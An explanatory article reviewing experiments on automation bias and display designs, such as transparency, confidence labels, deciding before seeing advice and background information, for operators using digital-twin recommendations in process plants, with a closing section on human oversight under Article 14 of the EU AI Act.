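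Another option is to give the explanation without the recommendation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work suggesting that people think harder when they have to reach the conclusion themselves. The pump's twin would then report that the vibration has doubled and that the next shutdown is six weeks away, and the operator would decide what to do. Operators would have no advice to copy, but they would also lose the twin's comparison of the options, which may be better than their own.

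### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows how an aid works and what it took into account. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot it, and conditions along the route, such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

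For half the missions, students saw only how much weight the aid gave each quality. For the other half, they also saw its scores for both vehicles and the conditions it had taken into account. If the map showed rain on the route but the rain symbol was missing from the scores, the aid had overlooked it. The researchers put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the cases where the advice was right, so that students couldn't rely on rejecting the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

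About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. The last two columns cover only these students:

| | Less reasoning shown | More reasoning shown | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 74% | 64% |
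| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Showing more of the aid's reasoning improved students' discrimination between right and wrong advice, and they decided faster and reported less workload. But the whole improvement came from accepting more of the right advice, and they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. A similar display at the pump might keep operators from rejecting good recommendations, but this result is no reason to expect them to reject more bad ones, such as a wrong "keep running" that leads to a seized bearing.

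These rates imply that the students chose the right vehicle about 82 per cent of the time with the sparse display and 87 per cent with the full one, compared with about 83 per cent in practice trials without the aid. The aid, which was less accurate than the students, therefore seems to have helped only when they could see its reasoning, although practice may account for some of the gain.

Greater transparency doesn't always help. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which it made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling right advice from wrong.

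*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) found no significant benefit from showing people how an automated aid reached its advice. In the study, 24 chemical engineering students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, had a minor fault or had failed. The aid gave its own estimate, which was right in 40 of 48 cases. Depending on the display, students also saw how much weight the aid gave to each reading, the rules it had followed, both or neither. None of the displays made a significant difference to how often students used right advice or rejected wrong advice, or to their trust, workload or speed.

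However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each student saw only two wrong estimates with each display, which makes 48 for the whole group. Showing the weights raised the odds of rejecting wrong advice by an estimated 43 per cent, but the study's standard error implies a 95 per cent range from 40 per cent lower odds to more than three times higher.

The students also needed the aid's reasoning less than those in the vehicle experiment did, because Rajabiyazdi and colleagues had taught them to work out each component's condition from sensor graphs and thresholds that were always on the screen. In the vehicle experiment, the full display did part of the arithmetic for participants. Transparency may therefore help most when it saves operators a calculation.

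### Showing how confident the aid is

A confidence display should direct operators' attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. In the vehicle experiment, 40 per cent of the "somewhat confident" advice was wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the "highly confident" advice. Students accepted more of the highly confident advice, whether it was right or wrong, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't.

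It is sensible to accept advice more readily when it is more likely to be right, but doing so could improve accuracy only slightly in this task. Students made the right choice in about 88 per cent of cases with highly confident advice. If they had always accepted that advice, they would have been right in 90 per cent of those cases, and their overall accuracy would have risen by only about one percentage point.

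Confidence displays can also lead people to reject good advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots using an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them said they always went against low-confidence advice, including when it was right. If the pump's twin is 60 per cent sure that the bearing needs replacing, an operator who does the opposite because the confidence seems low will usually be wrong.

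### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing step interrupts the routine of reading a recommendation and accepting it. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait for it. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these steps than with ordinary explanations. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) points out that the steps that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

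Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The steps were least effective for people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, and these people may most need a reason to stop and check.

Letting people ask for advice seems to change how much they use it more than how well they judge it. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, when participants left optional advice unopened, their odds of answering correctly were 28 per cent lower than with automatic advice if the AI was right, and about twice as high if it was wrong. Participants followed advice more often when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically, but asking may not have caused this difference, because they may have asked mainly about the pairs they found hard.

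Yan's experiment with trainee teachers is better evidence for deciding before seeing the advice. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had already recorded their own judgement had 60 per cent lower odds of repeating both the teaching plan it recommended and the reason it gave. For final accuracy, too, the clear benefit of deciding first was in cases where the advice was wrong.

Whether this would help a plant depends on how often its twin is wrong, because half of Yan's recommendations were misleading. Suppose operators who see the twin's advice first make the right decision in 95 per cent of cases when it is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. If deciding first changed their odds as much as it changed the trainees', these figures would become about 94 and 56 per cent:

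| Share of the twin's advice that is wrong | Accuracy when the advice comes first | Accuracy when operators decide first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 90.2% |

Deciding first would reduce accuracy slightly with a very reliable twin and improve it slightly with a less reliable one. The loss of accuracy when the advice is right is uncertain, because Yan's estimate was not statistically significant. The table also counts all errors as equally bad, which would not suit a plant where a seized bearing costs far more than an unnecessary repair.

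Deciding first also takes time, because the operator has to study every case as if there were no twin. A plant could reasonably require it for a repair decision that can wait until the afternoon, but not for an alarm that needs an answer within minutes.

### Telling people where the model fails

If operators know when a twin is likely to be wrong, they can limit their doubts to those cases. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in a preregistered experiment. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of moles and other skin marks. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI.

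Participants received one of five introductions to the AI. One gave no examples, while three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated how accurate it was. The researchers compared these ratings with the AI's actual performance.

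The warning slightly changed participants' ratings of individual predictions, but only compared with the introduction that gave no examples. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole. Participants' ratings also came no closer to the AI's performance over the 15 cases.

The different introductions accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the gap between trust in individual predictions and the AI's performance, while the set of photographs accounted for about 31 per cent. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the AI's accuracy varied between the sets, so this gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. The set of photographs accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

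The experiment measured trust but not decisions, so it can't show whether the warning helped participants tell good advice from bad. Participants also never learned the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to discover when the AI was wrong. Feedback may matter more than the warning. In the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, for instance, people checked an aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail in training than after only hearing that it could.

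A warning may also help more if it tells people when to doubt the advice. Knowing that a blurred photograph can change the result doesn't tell people which of 15 clear photographs to doubt, and "small changes in the data can alter the recommendation" would leave a pump operator with the same problem. "Nobody has validated this twin for cooling water above 28 degrees" would be much more useful, because the operator can read the water temperature. However, it might also make operators reject right advice above 28 degrees, unless they treat the warning as a reason to check the advice.

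### Helping operators judge the plan themselves

Operators may judge a recommendation better if they first look at the situation it applies to. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this with 180 online volunteers, who decided whether a spacecraft should attempt a landing on Mars. Some saw only charts of the proposed landing, including its speed and heating. Others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather near the landing site and the angle at which the craft would enter the atmosphere. Everyone made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again.

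The AI was always right for half the volunteers. For the other 90, it was right 60 per cent of the time and failed under particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not reveal. Among these 90, people who had seen the background information accepted significantly less of the wrong advice, with agreement falling towards 40 per cent. They also tended to accept more of the right advice, as one would expect if they were better at telling the two apart. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, a journal article on this work, adds that people could identify the situations in which the AI was unreliable.

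The design favoured this result in two ways. First, the AI failed in certain weather, and the background information included the weather. Second, people who saw this information also saw the AI's rating of the conditions as safe or risky, which was always correct. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra advice.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared background information with a one-sentence explanation of the AI's recommendation. The AI was right 60 per cent of the time, and its explanation always supported its recommendation, even when the recommendation was wrong. People made the right final decision about 70 per cent of the time with neither kind of help, and about 80 per cent with either or both. Those who had only the explanation changed their minds to match the AI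 slightly more often.

The groups given neither kind of help or only background information came from the earlier experiments, so this was not a single randomised comparison. Still, explanations helped here, even though they sometimes supported the wrong decision. This may be because each explanation named two or three of the charts on the screen, so people could quickly see whether those charts matched it.

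Both kinds of help took extra time and made the task more mentally demanding. In the 2023 study, some people also had to mark each of the six landing charts as good, bad or uncertain. Marking the charts added to their work and frustration but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI. In the 2024 study, Srivastava and Feigh found that marking the charts accounted for most of the extra time. These results suggest that a plant should choose background information that could change the decision before asking operators to fill in more forms.

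For the pump, useful background might include the water temperature, the load planned for the coming weeks, the date of the last shaft alignment and whether a spare bearing is in stock. An operator who reads that a crew realigned the shaft yesterday has a reason to question a wear estimate based on last week's vibration.

### Designs for digital twins and process plants

A digital twin can contain far more data than an operator has time to read. Camara Dit Pinto, Villeneuve and colleagues (2024), in *Reality anchor methodology*, propose choosing what to display by studying how operators understand a situation. They call the pieces of information that operators need "reality anchors". Designers first read the plant's procedures and interview operators, then build a prototype and watch operators use it. They can then remove anchors that nobody uses and add missing ones in the next version.

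The researchers tried this with the energy company TotalEnergies, for a gas leak at an offshore oil and gas facility. They identified about 30 anchors, including the leak's position, the wind, the status of each gas sensor and where people were working. Five control room operators, each with more than 15 years' experience, then handled five simulated leaks with a prototype twin. In some scenarios, one sensor raised an alarm that no other sensor confirmed, so the operators had to look for other evidence. A pump operator should do the same when a twin's recommendation depends on one sensor.

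The operators rarely opened sensor names or detailed equipment data, which suggests that designers could remove some of these to make the screen easier to read. Every anchor the operators mentioned in their reports was already on the researchers' list. The operators also reported having spare mental capacity.

This is useful evidence about what belongs on the screen, but it doesn't show that the design improves reliance. The experiment had no comparison group and did not measure how operators responded to right and wrong recommendations. The researchers recorded which information was visible, but without an eye-tracker they couldn't record what operators looked at. The method also takes a lot of experts' time, and plants may find that hard to spare.

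A reliability indicator is a small addition to an existing screen. *Effects of Reliability Indicators on Usage, Acceptance and Preference* (2022) had ten experts in digital tools for construction try two versions of a decision aid for a renovation project. When the aid showed how reliable its information was, the experts tended to be more willing to make preliminary decisions, and they adjusted their confidence and reliance to the reliability shown. The paper recommends displays such as traffic lights, with an explanation of the rating.

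Adjusting reliance in this way helps only if the indicator is accurate. If the pump's twin shows a green light because data are arriving on time, operators may rely on it more even when the sensor has drifted. To find out whether the indicator helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, researchers would also need to count how often people accepted each kind with each version.

For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) worked with operators at a Swedish paper mill. Their prototype predicted the brightness of bleached pulp. It showed uncertainty as a shaded band around the forecast and gave a confidence percentage, with information about what the percentage was based on. Operators could also compare past forecasts with actual results and see how changing an input affected the forecast.

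Four people from the mill tried the prototype before the designers made their final changes. On a scale from −2 to +2, they gave it an average of 0.9 for usefulness and 1.0 for satisfaction. They particularly valued the record of past forecasts, because the mill's current system made it hard to review earlier decisions. But in earlier interviews, one operator had warned that such a record could give a false sense of security, since conditions keep changing. Sorting the record by conditions would partly answer this objection, because the pump's operator could then see how the twin had performed in previous heatwaves as well as over the whole year.

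Most of the four understood a confidence of 42 per cent as the chance that the forecast would match the result, but they said the number meant little without context. For a quantity such as brightness, someone has to define how close a forecast must be to count as a match. A forecast might have a 42 per cent chance of being within one unit of the true value and a 90 per cent chance of being within three. If any brightness within three units is acceptable, the operator needs the second figure. Similarly, a pump operator would learn more from the chance that the bearing lasts until the shutdown than from the twin's confidence in an exact number of weeks.

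One participant said that poorly calibrated sensors would make the system hard to trust, however it presented its predictions. The thesis says that communicating uncertainty well supports appropriate reliance, but its evidence is operators' comments on the prototype. It did not test whether they accepted more correct forecasts or rejected more incorrect ones.

### Accountability

Experiments have had mixed results on whether accountability reduces automation bias. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, accountability made no significant difference to the 25 airline pilots who took part.

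The results may differ because pilots are already accountable for their flights and another reminder adds little. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Experienced plant operators probably resemble the pilots more than the students in this respect, so telling them that they are responsible for their decisions may change nothing.

The students may have made fewer errors under wrong advice because they judged the aid more accurately, or because they had become less willing to follow it. If they had reliable gauges to consult, as students did in the 1999 experiment, a likely explanation is that they checked the advice more often.

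Accountability can also make people follow advice more closely if following it is easier to defend than departing from it. Operators at the paper mill adjust the bleaching process with the help of standard recipes. One told Ljungberg and Kjellberg that when others formally make the decision, "you feel safe knowing its not your own head on the line". Several people who tried the prototype said they could use its forecasts to justify their decisions. If a plant accepts "the twin recommended it" as a full explanation, operators who are held accountable have a reason to agree with the twin.

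A plant can reduce this risk by asking operators what evidence they examined, both after they accept a recommendation and after they reject one. This takes time, so it makes sense to ask only about decisions where a check is worth the time.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system recommends decisions. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with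 the necessary competence, training and authority.

Training experiments by Bahner and colleagues suggest that awareness of automation bias alone gives operators little protection against it. Adding a warning to a plant's training manual may therefore change very little in the control room. Operators would have a better chance of catching an error if they had practiced with wrong recommendations and could check evidence that doesn't come from the twin's own sensors.

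Article 14 covers only some industrial twins. The Act defines AI as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce their outputs, so a twin that only applies rules written by engineers may not count as AI. A twin that does count is high-risk mainly when it is a safety component in one of two settings. The first is the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The second is a product, such as certain machinery, that EU law requires to undergo an independent safety assessment.

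A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. If the pump cools equipment in a furniture factory and its twin only helps schedule repairs, Article 14 probably doesn't apply. Article 14 may well apply if the pump supplies a city's heating network and a wrong "keep running" recommendation could endanger people. The twin's intended use matters more than its technology, so the same software could be high-risk at one site and not at the other.

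The EU AI Act, as adopted, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for requirements on high-risk uses such as energy and water supply, and 2 August 2027 for safety components of products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so a plant needs to check the amended text before relying on the original dates. If a high-risk digital twin was already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the requirements generally apply only once its design changes significantly.
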